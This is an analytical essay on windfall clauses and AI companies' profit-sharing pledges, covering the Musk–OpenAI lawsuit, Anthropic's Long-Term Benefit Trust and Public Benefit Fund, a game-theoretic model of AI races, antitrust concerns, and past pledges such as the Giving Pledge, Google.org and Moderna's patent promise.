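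OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any claim by sending most of his donations through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that legally own the money, although the donor recommends where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers replied that such a rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She also applied California law to OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit, because its assets and main activities were in California.

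A donation to a charity creates a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. The evidence conflicted on what Musk had asked for, so the judge left it to be decided at trial whether a trust existed.

Musk dropped his fraud claims against OpenAI and Altman shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). In his remaining claims, he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone (Fortune, 2026). He also wanted Altman off OpenAI's board.

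After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and said substantial evidence supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

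The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. OpenAI could point to warnings before those dates. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

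The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes Musk promising to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There appears to be no appeal ruling yet.

The result leaves open the main question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The ruling on standing could encourage other donors to sue, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and other judges don't have to follow it. The verdict also suggests that gradual change is hard to challenge, because a donor may have little harm to show after the first small step and may be too late to sue by the time the harm is obvious.

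Even if Musk had won, the ruling would have settled little about sharing AI profits. The conditions he described concerned nonprofit status and open technology, and he didn't claim that his gifts had bought the public a fixed share of OpenAI's earnings. He was also an awkward representative for the public because he owned a competing AI company, xAI, and led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. OpenAI used the bid to argue that he objected to a transfer only when somebody else was the buyer. The 1964 decision had limited standing partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, which is a reasonable concern when the plaintiff is a rival with a grievance.

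### Who can rewrite a pledge

Companies can legally end many of their pledges because they have kept the right to change them. A board can normally cancel an ordinary company policy in one meeting. Changing a Delaware company's charter generally requires votes by both the board and the stockholders. Changing a contract requires the other party's consent, so a pledge made by contract is the safest of the three if that party is independent of the company.

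OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to change its stated mission, and the Foundation must first give California Attorney General Rob Bonta 21 days' notice. That gives Bonta time to go to court, but he can't veto the change on his own. The Foundation's board can make other decisions, such as how much to donate each year, without anyone's permission as long as it acts within the Foundation's charitable purpose.

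Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so if they and the board wanted to drop a commitment that depended only on an ordinary vote, the other stockholders couldn't stop them. The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust because it thought PBC status was not enough. Directors of a PBC may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The Trust is a stockholder with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

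The original design had five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who would serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The Trust does not distribute gains itself, and it has no published power to order Anthropic to make a payment. Anthropic must notify it of certain major actions, but this gives the Trust much less power than a veto would. If the board refused to add shares to the Public Benefit Fund, the trustees' main recourse would be to replace the directors they had elected.

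The Trust's power to elect directors may be weaker than Anthropic first promised. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) still describes the Trust as electing most of the board. But under the terms of the listing, the Trust fills only three of the seven seats by itself, so it needs the founders' cooperation to elect a majority.

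Stockholders may also be able to change the Trust against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree to most changes, but it also wrote "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic did not publish the percentages in its announcement, which an outsider would need to judge how secure the Trust is.

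Anthropic defends this failsafe as a way to correct an experiment, since few people design a new institution well on the first attempt. The argument has some force, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue a strange idea of the public good, and nobody else could remove them. The objection is that stockholders would most want to use the failsafe when the Trust was costing them a lot of money, which could be when the public most needed the Trust. A safer version would also require approval from someone with nothing to gain, such as a court.

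The stock market listing changed who could use the failsafe. If the failsafe survived the listing and counts the same votes as other decisions, no supermajority is possible without the founders. This protects the Trust from new investors who only want higher profits, but it offers less protection from the founders. If the threshold were 75%, for instance, the founders would need only about half of everyone else's votes to change the Trust.

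The new investors may well become impatient. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. But Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that under the prospectus, investors provide money but don't get the power to decide. According to Popular AI, the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but it also gives a small group great power over how Anthropic develops and uses its AI.

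For anyone relying on Anthropic's pledges, the founders' intentions therefore matter more than stock market sentiment. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which is some evidence of good faith, but good faith is a poor substitute for a right that someone else could enforce.

### Drafting choices that make a pledge harder to undo

The most useful protection is an independent party that signs the contract and has its own money and lawyers. The company should have no power to appoint that party's directors or cut its budget. Several distributors in different countries could sign the same pledge. A distributor in Kenya would then have its own right to sue and wouldn't have to persuade an American attorney general to act.

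That party also needs the right to refuse changes. OpenAI's agreement with California lists decisions that require the Foundation's written approval, and a company could include the amount of its pledge, the formula and the recipients in a similar list. The people who hold this power should not sit on the company's board. They should also need permission from a court or another independent body to give it up, which would avoid the weakness in OpenAI's Class N shares.

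The board could be allowed to increase a pledge on its own but need the distributor's consent to reduce it. The company could then correct mistakes, as Anthropic wants, but would not be able to abandon the pledge easily.

OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. As another safeguard, a charter could apply the same rule to decisions about pledged money or shares. Directors could not then defend cutting a pledge by saying they had balanced the public's interests against investors'.

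Shares that an independent charity already holds are safer still, because the company would have to sue to get them back. A signed document should accompany the transfer and state what the shares are for and who may enforce those terms. Musk spent much of his case arguing over what a few emails meant, when a one-page gift agreement could have settled whether he had attached conditions to his gifts.

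A written contract can also extend the time limit that defeated him. Delaware lets the parties to a contract worth at least $100,000 agree on a period of up to 20 years for bringing a claim. The company could promise to report every change that might affect the pledge, so the distributor would not have to infer those changes from press releases.

The contract needs a separate rule for a sale of the company. California's memorandum covers OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiaries. If the Foundation approved a sale of the operating company, that company would stop being a subsidiary, and its new owner could argue that the commitments no longer applied to it. Anthropic's Trust faces a similar risk because its power comes from shares in Anthropic, which a merger could cancel or exchange. The contract should therefore require any buyer to sign it and let the distributor ask a court to stop the deal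 before it closes, because a judge will find it much harder to separate the businesses once the buyer has combined them.

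## Whether companies gain by signing, and the effect on competition between them

Terms that make a pledge hard to undo also make it less attractive to sign. Signing is voluntary, so companies need some benefit in return for accepting a contract strict enough to rely on. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile government action. Other researchers have since suggested that pledges could also make the race to build advanced AI safer.

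### What a company gets for its promise

Customers and the public may think better of a company that promises to share its gains. Some studies cited by O'Keefe and colleagues find that companies spending more on social causes also do better financially, though successful companies can more easily afford to be generous. Generosity can also attract customers. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude.

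Signing may help AI labs hire and keep staff. Labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, and staff at Google and Microsoft have protested against uses of AI they objected to. In one study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one, although the companies may have differed in other ways. Matching its employees' donations cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which examines the company's stock market filing.

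The most a company could gain by signing depends on how governments respond. A government has less reason to seize a company or tax it heavily if the company has already promised part of its profits to the public. The promise might help most abroad, because a country that seized the company would anger every other country expecting a share of the profits.

An AI company's pledge could draw attention to the size of its future profits, since it suggests that the company might become enormously rich. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how large the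 profits were.

A pledge wouldn't have to reduce political risk by much to pay for itself. Giving away 5% of a company's shares costs the other shareholders about 5% of its value. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% tax payable in shares. The shareholders would break even if the gift made a tax like that about ten percentage points less likely.

A company that signs could end up paying both its pledge and new taxes. Larks, a forum user who had worked as an equity analyst, raised this in comments on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's 2020 forum post about the proposal. Larks thought the proposal was inconsistent about whether signing would reduce a company's taxes. O'Keefe replied that signing makes new taxes less likely but can't rule them out.

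### Why waiting raises the price

A company starts to gain goodwill when it signs, whereas large payments come years later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2020 that this timing makes signing worthwhile even if the benefits and costs are the same size. But the expected cost rises steeply as a windfall comes to look nearer and more likely, and they warned that time was running out.

Waiting also changes which companies want to sign. While nobody knows which company will win, each can treat a joint pledge as insurance, giving up part of its own possible fortune in return for a promise that no rival will keep everything. Once one company is clearly ahead, the others will still be happy to sign but will have little to share, and the leader would be giving up profits for protection it no longer needs.

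The benefits of signing can also rise over time. A company that faces public anger and a possible 50% tax has more to gain from goodwill than one that few voters have heard of. Companies may therefore still sign late, but their pledges would probably be smaller and come when they want something from the public.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack ask whether a joint pledge could benefit companies by making the race to build transformative AI less dangerous. They start from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

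In that model, n firms compete to build the technology first. Each firm's capability c, how fast it could go if it ignored safety, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each firm then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins.

Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. What a firm gets when a rival wins safely depends on its enmity, e. If e is 0.4, the firm considers a rival's safe victory 40% as bad as a disaster, so that outcome is worth 0.6. On average, then, the firms receive:

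winner: s

loser: (1 − e) × s, where s is the winner's safety level

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

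The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front. If its lead, Δ, is smaller than the level of enmity, e, that safety level is Δ/e. Otherwise, it chooses full safety. The leader therefore takes more risk when its lead is small or enmity is strong.

The average risk over all possible capabilities, when μ is at least as large as e, is

disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

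Bova and colleagues use a case with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, which they consider neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. The formula gives a disaster risk of 23%. Before the race starts, each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is half of 0.77 plus half of 0.5 × 0.77, or 0.578.

### How a shared pledge shrinks the prize

Bova and colleagues then let all the firms promise that the winner will donate a share t of the prize. "Donation enmity", d, is a measure of how much a firm dislikes donating to the chosen causes. If d is 0.3, a firm considers donating the whole prize 30% as bad as a disaster, so a full donation is worth 0.7 to it.

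The pledge has two effects:

value of the prize to the winner = 1 − td

effective enmity = e × (1 − t)/(1 − td)

The first is the cost of the pledge. The second is its benefit, because firms care less about who wins when much of the money will go to the same causes anyway. The leader can then choose a higher safety level without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. With d = 0.3, the equations give these results for the two-firm case:

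| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 23% | 0.578 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 22% | 0.582 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 21% | 0.586 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 14% | 0.624 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.700 |

If the firms pledge everything, no firm gains by beating a rival, so the winner is fully safe and every firm gets 1 − d. They should sign such a pledge if 1 − d is at least 0.578, which means d is at most about 0.42.

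The table also shows how much the good result depends on the size of the pledge. In this model, a pledge of about 10% of profits, as in the 2020 proposal's main example, lowers the disaster risk by less than two percentage points. If every lab matched the 5% of shares that Anthropic has committed, the risk would fall by less than one point.

Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a pledge is 45%, and each firm should sign a full pledge as long as d is below about 0.67. This threshold is higher than e, so firms would sign even if they disliked the causes more than they disliked a rival's victory. Greater enmity has a similar effect, as does a smaller μ, which brings the firms' capabilities closer together. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the pledge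 might then fall through.

### Whether the leader would stay in

A firm that signs before the race may regret it if it finds out it is ahead. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms rarely want to withdraw, because many would agree to a pledge even after learning every firm's capabilities.

Let s₀ be the leader's safety level without a pledge, and suppose it is below 1. A pledge then leaves the leader at least as well off as no pledge if

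(2d − 1)/d² ≤ t ≤ (1 − s₀)/d.

Some pledge meets this condition whenever d is no more than 1/(1 + s₀), which always holds when d is 0.5 or less. The leader prefers the smallest pledge that makes full safety possible, t = (1 − s₀)/(1 − ds₀). For example, in the two-firm case, a leader with a gap of 0.25 would choose a safety level of s₀ = 0.5 without a pledge. If d is 0.3, its best pledge is 59% of the prize, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.82. The losing firms gain from any pledge that the leader would accept.

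But a leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe has nothing to gain. That happens in about 56% of two-firm races. A leader that has already signed a full pledge has even more reason to leave, because it gets 0.7 if it stays and s₀ if there is no pledge. It would prefer no pledge when its gap is above 0.35, which happens in about 68% of two-firm races and 38% of five-firm races.

The claim that firms rarely want to withdraw is too strong for the paper's main case, though it is more accurate when many firms compete. The firm most likely to want to withdraw is also the most likely to owe the money. The model therefore supports signing early, but the contract must be one that a court would enforce against the leader.

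### The assumptions behind the result

Bova and colleagues don't test this theory on the behaviour of real companies. Their result depends most on every competitor signing. They propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only once all rivals have joined, so a single foreign lab or government project could block the pledge by not joining. Bova and colleagues don't study pledges that cross borders or include competitors other than firms, which they leave to later research.

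The model also has one winner and one round. It assumes that safety work always slows a company down, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts every firm equally. Some safety work makes products more reliable and easier to sell, which would reduce the pressure to race even without a pledge. If several companies share the market, a company that loses the race gives up less than the model implies.

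Finally, the model treats a firm as one person with views on charity. A donation enmity of 0.3 is plausible for a founder who wants to survive and has more money than they could ever spend, but less so for a pension fund that invests in AI companies to pay its members.

### Investors and innovation

O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the worry that investors would prefer companies that haven't signed. If so, companies that signed would raise less money and be more likely to lose the race. To address this, they suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new preferred shares with a better claim to windfall profits.

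Larks replied that paying in shares changes little, because a company can spend cash buying back the same number of shares. Giving new investors priority doesn't help much either, since priority matters mainly in bankruptcy, when no windfall is due. A company could exempt new shares from the pledge, but then it could keep issuing them until the pledge covered almost nothing. O'Keefe later said the best option was probably for the company to issue low-value shares that rank behind all others when it signs, and to hold them in trust.

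Anthropic's listing suggests that a modest pledge of shares doesn't deter investors. A month after announcing its Fund, Anthropic (2026) priced an offering of 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, at a price that Oreskovic notes was above the expected range. Buyers who know about a 5% gift can allow for it in the price they pay, so existing shareholders bear most of the cost. A large pledge that grows with success is harder to price, and OpenAI's cap may have deterred some investors.

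Larks also argued that a windfall clause would discourage innovation. An investment that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment, which is too little to justify the risk. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product (GWP). In the 20% bracket, the same investment would return 11%, compared with 15% after tax alone.

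O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat but thought its benefits probably outweighed this. The 2020 report defends the clause partly on the grounds that extremely unlikely payments hardly affect a company's decisions today. That is reasonable for a small, distant pledge, but a pledge that hardly affects decisions can't do much to slow a race either. A pledge large enough to make companies more careful would also give them less reason to invest.

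### Moral cover, and money that executives control

People who have done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly, which psychologists call moral licensing. An AI company might likewise use a pledge to excuse racing ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the risk but think the clause is worthwhile as long as governments and the public keep up the pressure on signatories.

Anthropic's case shows that a company can make a pledge and still race its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow down on its own. Nothing suggests that the Fund caused this strategy, but the pledge doesn't seem to have moderated it either, which is what the model would predict for a small pledge that no rival has to match.

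A more serious objection, from Larks (2023) in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, is that a pledge could increase the prize for the people who run the company. If a founder owns 10% of a company that has to give away half of its profits, and the founder chooses the recipients, the founder's personal share falls to 5% of profits, but the founder also directs another 50%. Many very rich people care more about influencing the world than about spending more on themselves. A rival who dislikes the founder's politics would also have more reason to race.

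This objection also applies within the 2021 model, which assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally. If executives instead value money they control at 0.9 and money a rival controls at 0.3, and the firms pledge everything, effective enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the disaster risk with two firms rises from 23% to 30%.

Ben West, a commenter on Larks's post, pointed out that the distributors outlined in 2020 would be independent of the company. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set up such a trust, and that management would greatly influence its design if one did. Larks thought board oversight wouldn't help much, because founders dominate the boards of many technology companies.

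As a remedy, Larks proposes that all the companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as everyone in the world in equal shares. Executives would then have nothing extra to control. Anthropic's Fund doesn't yet have this protection. Token Runner, citing the filing, reports that Anthropic's board will decide where the money goes until it approves a governance structure for the Fund.

### The motives behind the offers of 2025 and 2026

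The companies' recent offers fit the motives listed in 2020 much better than they fit the model. The OpenAI Foundation received its stake after negotiations with investors and two attorneys general, so the stake was partly a condition of being allowed to restructure. Anthropic announced its Fund a month before its stock market listing, amid "increasingly negative public reactions" to AI (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The next day, Elon Musk pledged to donate some of his SpaceX shares, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips.

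The companies say they need to share their wealth because AI could disrupt people's jobs and livelihoods. Anthropic also compares its Fund to executive pay. It says technology companies often promise their executives more shares as the company grows, and that it is "instead directing that equity to the public benefit". The schedule in its filing does resemble an executive's bonus plan, since each further addition to the Fund depends on the share price, with milestones that start from the listing price.

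Public relations can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's co-founders promised to give away 80% of their shares when they started the company, years before it needed to win over stock market investors. Consistent with the timing problem, the founders pledged most of their wealth when it was small and uncertain, while the company committed 5% of its shares when the company was worth about $1 trillion.

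None of these offers depends on a competitor making the same promise. They may win goodwill or discourage a tax, but they don't give rival labs the mutual insurance that makes signing worthwhile in the model.

### Whether competitors may pledge together

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, so it is a problem for any pledge that all of them must sign. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a joint pledge could be lawful. They cite the "5 percent club" of the 1960s and 1970s, an informal group of leading American companies that gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. They also note that the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, has accepted that joint social projects can be valuable without harming competition.

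The legal risk depends partly on who receives the money. Ramiro, a commenter on O'Keefe's post, suggested a "good cartel" in which AI companies would compensate one another's shareholders if one took the whole market. O'Keefe thought this might break antitrust law, and Larks thought the same about paying windfalls to investors in every AGI company. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, partly because they had pooled their profits, which gave each less reason to compete. Payments to an independent charity are safer because they don't make a competitor richer.

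Joint pledges still carry some antitrust risk, because the pledge in the 2021 model is meant to make winning matter less. A court might see an agreement to give away the whole prize as an agreement not to compete, even if the companies' motive was safety. A joint pledge of 5% or 10% would be much easier to defend, but it would do little to slow the race.

Careful drafting could reduce the risk. The distributor could offer every company the same contract and calculate payments from published accounts, so that rivals wouldn't need to exchange private forecasts. The contract should set a minimum pledge but no maximum, so that companies could still compete for staff and customers by promising more. Companies could also ask the Justice Department, the other main antitrust agency, for its view before signing.

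Legislation would be safer still, because companies aren't conspiring when they make a payment the law requires. Ramiro's impression was that financial reformers often begin by persuading banks that a scheme such as deposit insurance is in their common interest, and that the scheme becomes compulsory later so that no bank can benefit without contributing. AI companies that want a joint pledge could similarly ask Congress to require one, which would also bind American competitors that refused to sign.

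## How similar pledges by companies and billionaires have been kept

No company has owed money under a windfall clause, so evidence on whether one would pay must come from other large voluntary promises. Four recent ones are documented well enough to be useful: the Giving Pledge, Founders Pledge, Google's promise of 1% of its shares and profits, and Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents. Union Minière's 1946 offer to the colonial government of the Congo is older and much less well documented. For each promise, it matters whether it fixed an amount, whether anybody could claim it, whether the promisor could redefine it, and whether anyone checked that it was kept.

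### Half of a fortune, counted two ways

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. By mid-2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed. Jacobin's *What the Giving Pledge Really Gave Us* (2025) lists Elon Musk and Sam Altman among them, and notes that the pledge isn't legally binding.

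*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, is the most thorough check. It measures what each signer had given as a share of those gifts plus their remaining wealth. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had given at least half, and the average was 43%. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune before he died. Of the 32 families who signed in 2010 and were still billionaires, only Laura and John Arnold had given more than half, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left. The average for the 32 was 17.8%.

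Signers who have died are the better test, because living signers can still keep the promise in their wills. Collins and colleagues count eight of the 22 dead signers as having met the pledge and 13 as not having met it, which leaves one unaccounted for. They also give a smaller combined fortune for all 22 than for the 14 of them who signed in 2010, and some of the estates aren't settled. Even so, the errors would have to be large for the true record to be good.

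The figures for living signers look worse than they should. The average covers only people who are still billionaires, so it leaves out seven signers who dropped below a billion dollars largely because they gave so much away. The method also counts gifts at their value when the donor made them, but remaining wealth at today's prices. Suppose a founder gives away 50 of her 100 shares when they are worth $1 each, and the price then rises to $10. Her score is 9%, even though she gave away half her shares.

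Warren Buffett's giving looks very different depending on how it is measured. In 2006 he set aside $36 billion of shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, which was 83% of his wealth. Each year since then he has given away 5% of what remained. By 2024 that schedule would have moved about 62% of the shares, or roughly half of his 2006 fortune. But he scores 25% when his $55 billion of gifts is measured as a share of those gifts plus his remaining wealth of $162 billion.

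The pledge doesn't specify which way to count, and both are reasonable. The 32 families' wealth had grown by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation, so most fell further behind a target measured in dollars even as they gave. An AI founder who pledges a percentage of their wealth would have the same problem in a windfall, when their fortune would grow fastest.

Signers can also shrink the fortune before anyone measures it. Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in flight training, signed in 2012, a month before he died. He had already moved about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs. His will would have left nothing to charity if the United States had had no estate tax when he died.

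The Giving Pledge's administrators don't track who has given what. In *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025), the organisation responds to a study of its signers' giving, saying that the study used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The claim about foundations is wrong, since the study counts those gifts, and about 80% of the $206 billion that the 2010 signers have given went to private foundations. The criticism of the data is fair, because donors who give through limited liability companies, the form Anthropic chose for its Public Benefit Fund, don't have to disclose their gifts. Some signers may therefore have given more than is publicly known.

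It is also hard to tell whether signing the Giving Pledge makes anyone more generous. George Soros never signed, yet Fortune (2026) reports that he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. O'Keefe and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people gave more if they had committed in advance, but note that those findings may not apply to companies. Chuck Collins, the lead author of the 2025 study, doesn't want the pledge to shut down, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).

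### A contract that falls due on a sale

Founders Pledge, a charity that works with technology entrepreneurs, asks founders to make a binding commitment to give a percentage of whatever they receive when they sell their shares in their company. This resembles a small windfall clause, because founders sign while the shares may still turn out to be worthless and pay only after a success. A sale is also a convenient trigger because it happens on a known date, puts a price on the shares and provides the cash to pay with.

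Founders Pledge members had pledged more than $11.5 billion by April 2025 and donated over $1.5 billion, according to the organization's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. Donations had passed $2 billion by the time of its review of that year, *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of*.

A founder who hasn't sold owes nothing yet, and one whose company fails will never owe anything, so these totals don't show that members have kept about 13% of their promises. Measuring that would require the amount paid as a share of the amount that has fallen due, which Founders Pledge doesn't seem to publish. All of these totals also come from the charity itself.

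Donations can also take time to reach the cause. In 2025 members contributed $359 million through Founders Pledge, which paid out $297 million in grants. This delay is much shorter than at many private foundations, which can hold a donor's gift for decades.

### When the company keeps the accounts

Before Google went public in 2004, its founders told investors in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that they intended to give a new foundation "employee time and approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". A year later, Sandberg (2005) specified in *About Google.org* that Google would commit 3 million shares over a period of up to 20 years, plus 1% of each year's profits.

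But Google would be "donating and investing" this money, so buying a stake in a start-up could count. It gave the Google Foundation $90 million and didn't expect to give it more for the foreseeable future. Google counted that gift as about 300,000 of the 3 million shares, according to techpartner.news. O'Keefe and colleagues write that Google "followed through" on its promise in 2005, but by then it had covered only a tenth of the shares.

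Most of the rest stayed inside the company, in a division called Google.org that could invest for profit, lobby and develop products. The division didn't have to publish what it spent. The Stanford Social Innovation Review found in 2010 that Google.org had made only $100 million in grants and investments over five years.

Google nevertheless said it was meeting its goal. One percent of its annual profits of about $6.5 billion was $65 million, and a twentieth of 1% of its $160 billion market value was another $80 million, for a target of roughly $145 million a year. Jacquelline Fuller, a Google.org director, put the company's giving in 2009 at $170 million, including free advertising for charities and other gifts in kind, which can cost a company much less than their list price. The next year Google counted $184 million, of which only 15% went to Google.org's projects, according to HuffPost's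 *Google's Philanthropy Branch Shifts Focus To Technical Engineering*.

Google's giving has since grown a great deal. Martin (2025), in *What Google's Giving Means Locally*, reports that it gave $765 million in cash in 2024, more than any other company on the *Silicon Valley Business Journal*'s list of corporate donors. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion that year, so the cash was about 0.75% of its profits, not counting anything for the shares.

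The promise of shares is harder to judge because its value depends almost entirely on when Google counted them as given. The 3 million shares were worth $900 million to $1 billion in 2005. After later splits they would be 120 million shares, or about 1% of Alphabet, worth about $30 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at $2.96 trillion. Over two decades, Google.org and the company's employees have provided nearly $6 billion to organisations around the world. This may be enough to keep the promise on Google's own terms, but an outsider can't confirm it without a record of how many shares Google counted each year and at what price.

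If Google had transferred 3 million shares to an independent foundation in 2004, it would be clear whether the company had kept its pledge. The foundation would have gained from the growth in the shares' value, and Google couldn't have met part of its pledge with advertising.

### When the company can change its mind

On 8 October 2020, while it was still developing its COVID-19 vaccine, the American drug company Moderna announced that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". On 7 March 2022 it narrowed the promise. It said it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but it expected companies selling elsewhere to respect its patents or buy a licence. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of a competing vaccine.

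The change was made partly because, as Moderna pointed out, richer countries no longer had a shortage of vaccines. But the patents had also become far more valuable. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine has reportedly brought in more than $75 billion since the start of 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*.

In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), at the High Court of Justice in London, Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the promise in Moderna's 2020 statement bound it until 5 May 2023, when the World Health Organization's emergency committee advised that the international emergency was over. Mr Justice Richards held that the statement amounted to consent to use the patents, even for companies already developing vaccines, but that Moderna could withdraw this consent at any time and had done so in March 2022.

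The promise was not a contract because Moderna had made no offer to Pfizer and BioNTech, and they had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. They also conceded that they hadn't relied on the promise when they made their vaccine. The promise was uncertain because Moderna had never defined the end of the pandemic, which any manufacturer would need to know.

Moderna had also added a standard paragraph that American companies use to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. In it, Moderna classed the promise as a "forward-looking statement" and warned that such statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". Pfizer and BioNTech argued that this paragraph mattered only to investors, but the judge read it as reserving Moderna's right to change its mind. The Petrie-Flom Center (2024), a health law centre at Harvard, also says the paragraph allowed Moderna to revoke its pledge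 before the pandemic ended.

Moderna kept its promise everywhere for 17 months, then withdrew it in richer countries nearly 14 months before the date Pfizer and BioNTech wanted. It went beyond its original promise in the 92 poorer countries. This record is better than the lawsuits might suggest, but companies in the most profitable markets lost their protection when it was worth the most. Listed AI companies use the same kind of boilerplate, so anyone relying on an announced pledge should check whether the fine print negates it. The judge thought Moderna's statement was still useful to rivals because it showed that Moderna would probably agree to a proper contract if asked.

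### When the recipient refuses

The colonial governor turned down the cheque Union Minière offered, and nobody in the Congo received anything. O'Keefe and colleagues present the offer as a precedent for distributing a windfall, but it is better evidence that a company might offer one.

The company hadn't promised anything in advance. It chose the amount itself and offered the money to a government that had its own reasons to refuse, and the people who might have benefited could not accept it in the government's place. A company could avoid this problem by naming several recipients in its pledge and requiring the money to go to the next one if the first refuses.

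### Which features go with payment

| Promise | Was the amount fixed? | Could anyone claim it? | Could the promisor redefine it? | Who checked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge | At least half of a fortune, with no rule for measuring it | No | Yes | Outside researchers | Eight of 22 dead American signers gave half |
| Founders Pledge | A percentage of the proceeds of a sale | Yes, under a binding commitment | Not freely | The charity itself | More than $2 billion paid, but the amount due is unknown |
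| Google | About 1% of shares and profits | No | Yes | Google | Large gifts, but no way to confirm the full amount |
| Moderna | No sum, and no clear end date | No | Yes | A court | Kept for 17 months, then only in 92 countries |
| Union Minière | A single cheque | No, though the government could have accepted it | It set the amount itself | Nobody | Nothing paid |

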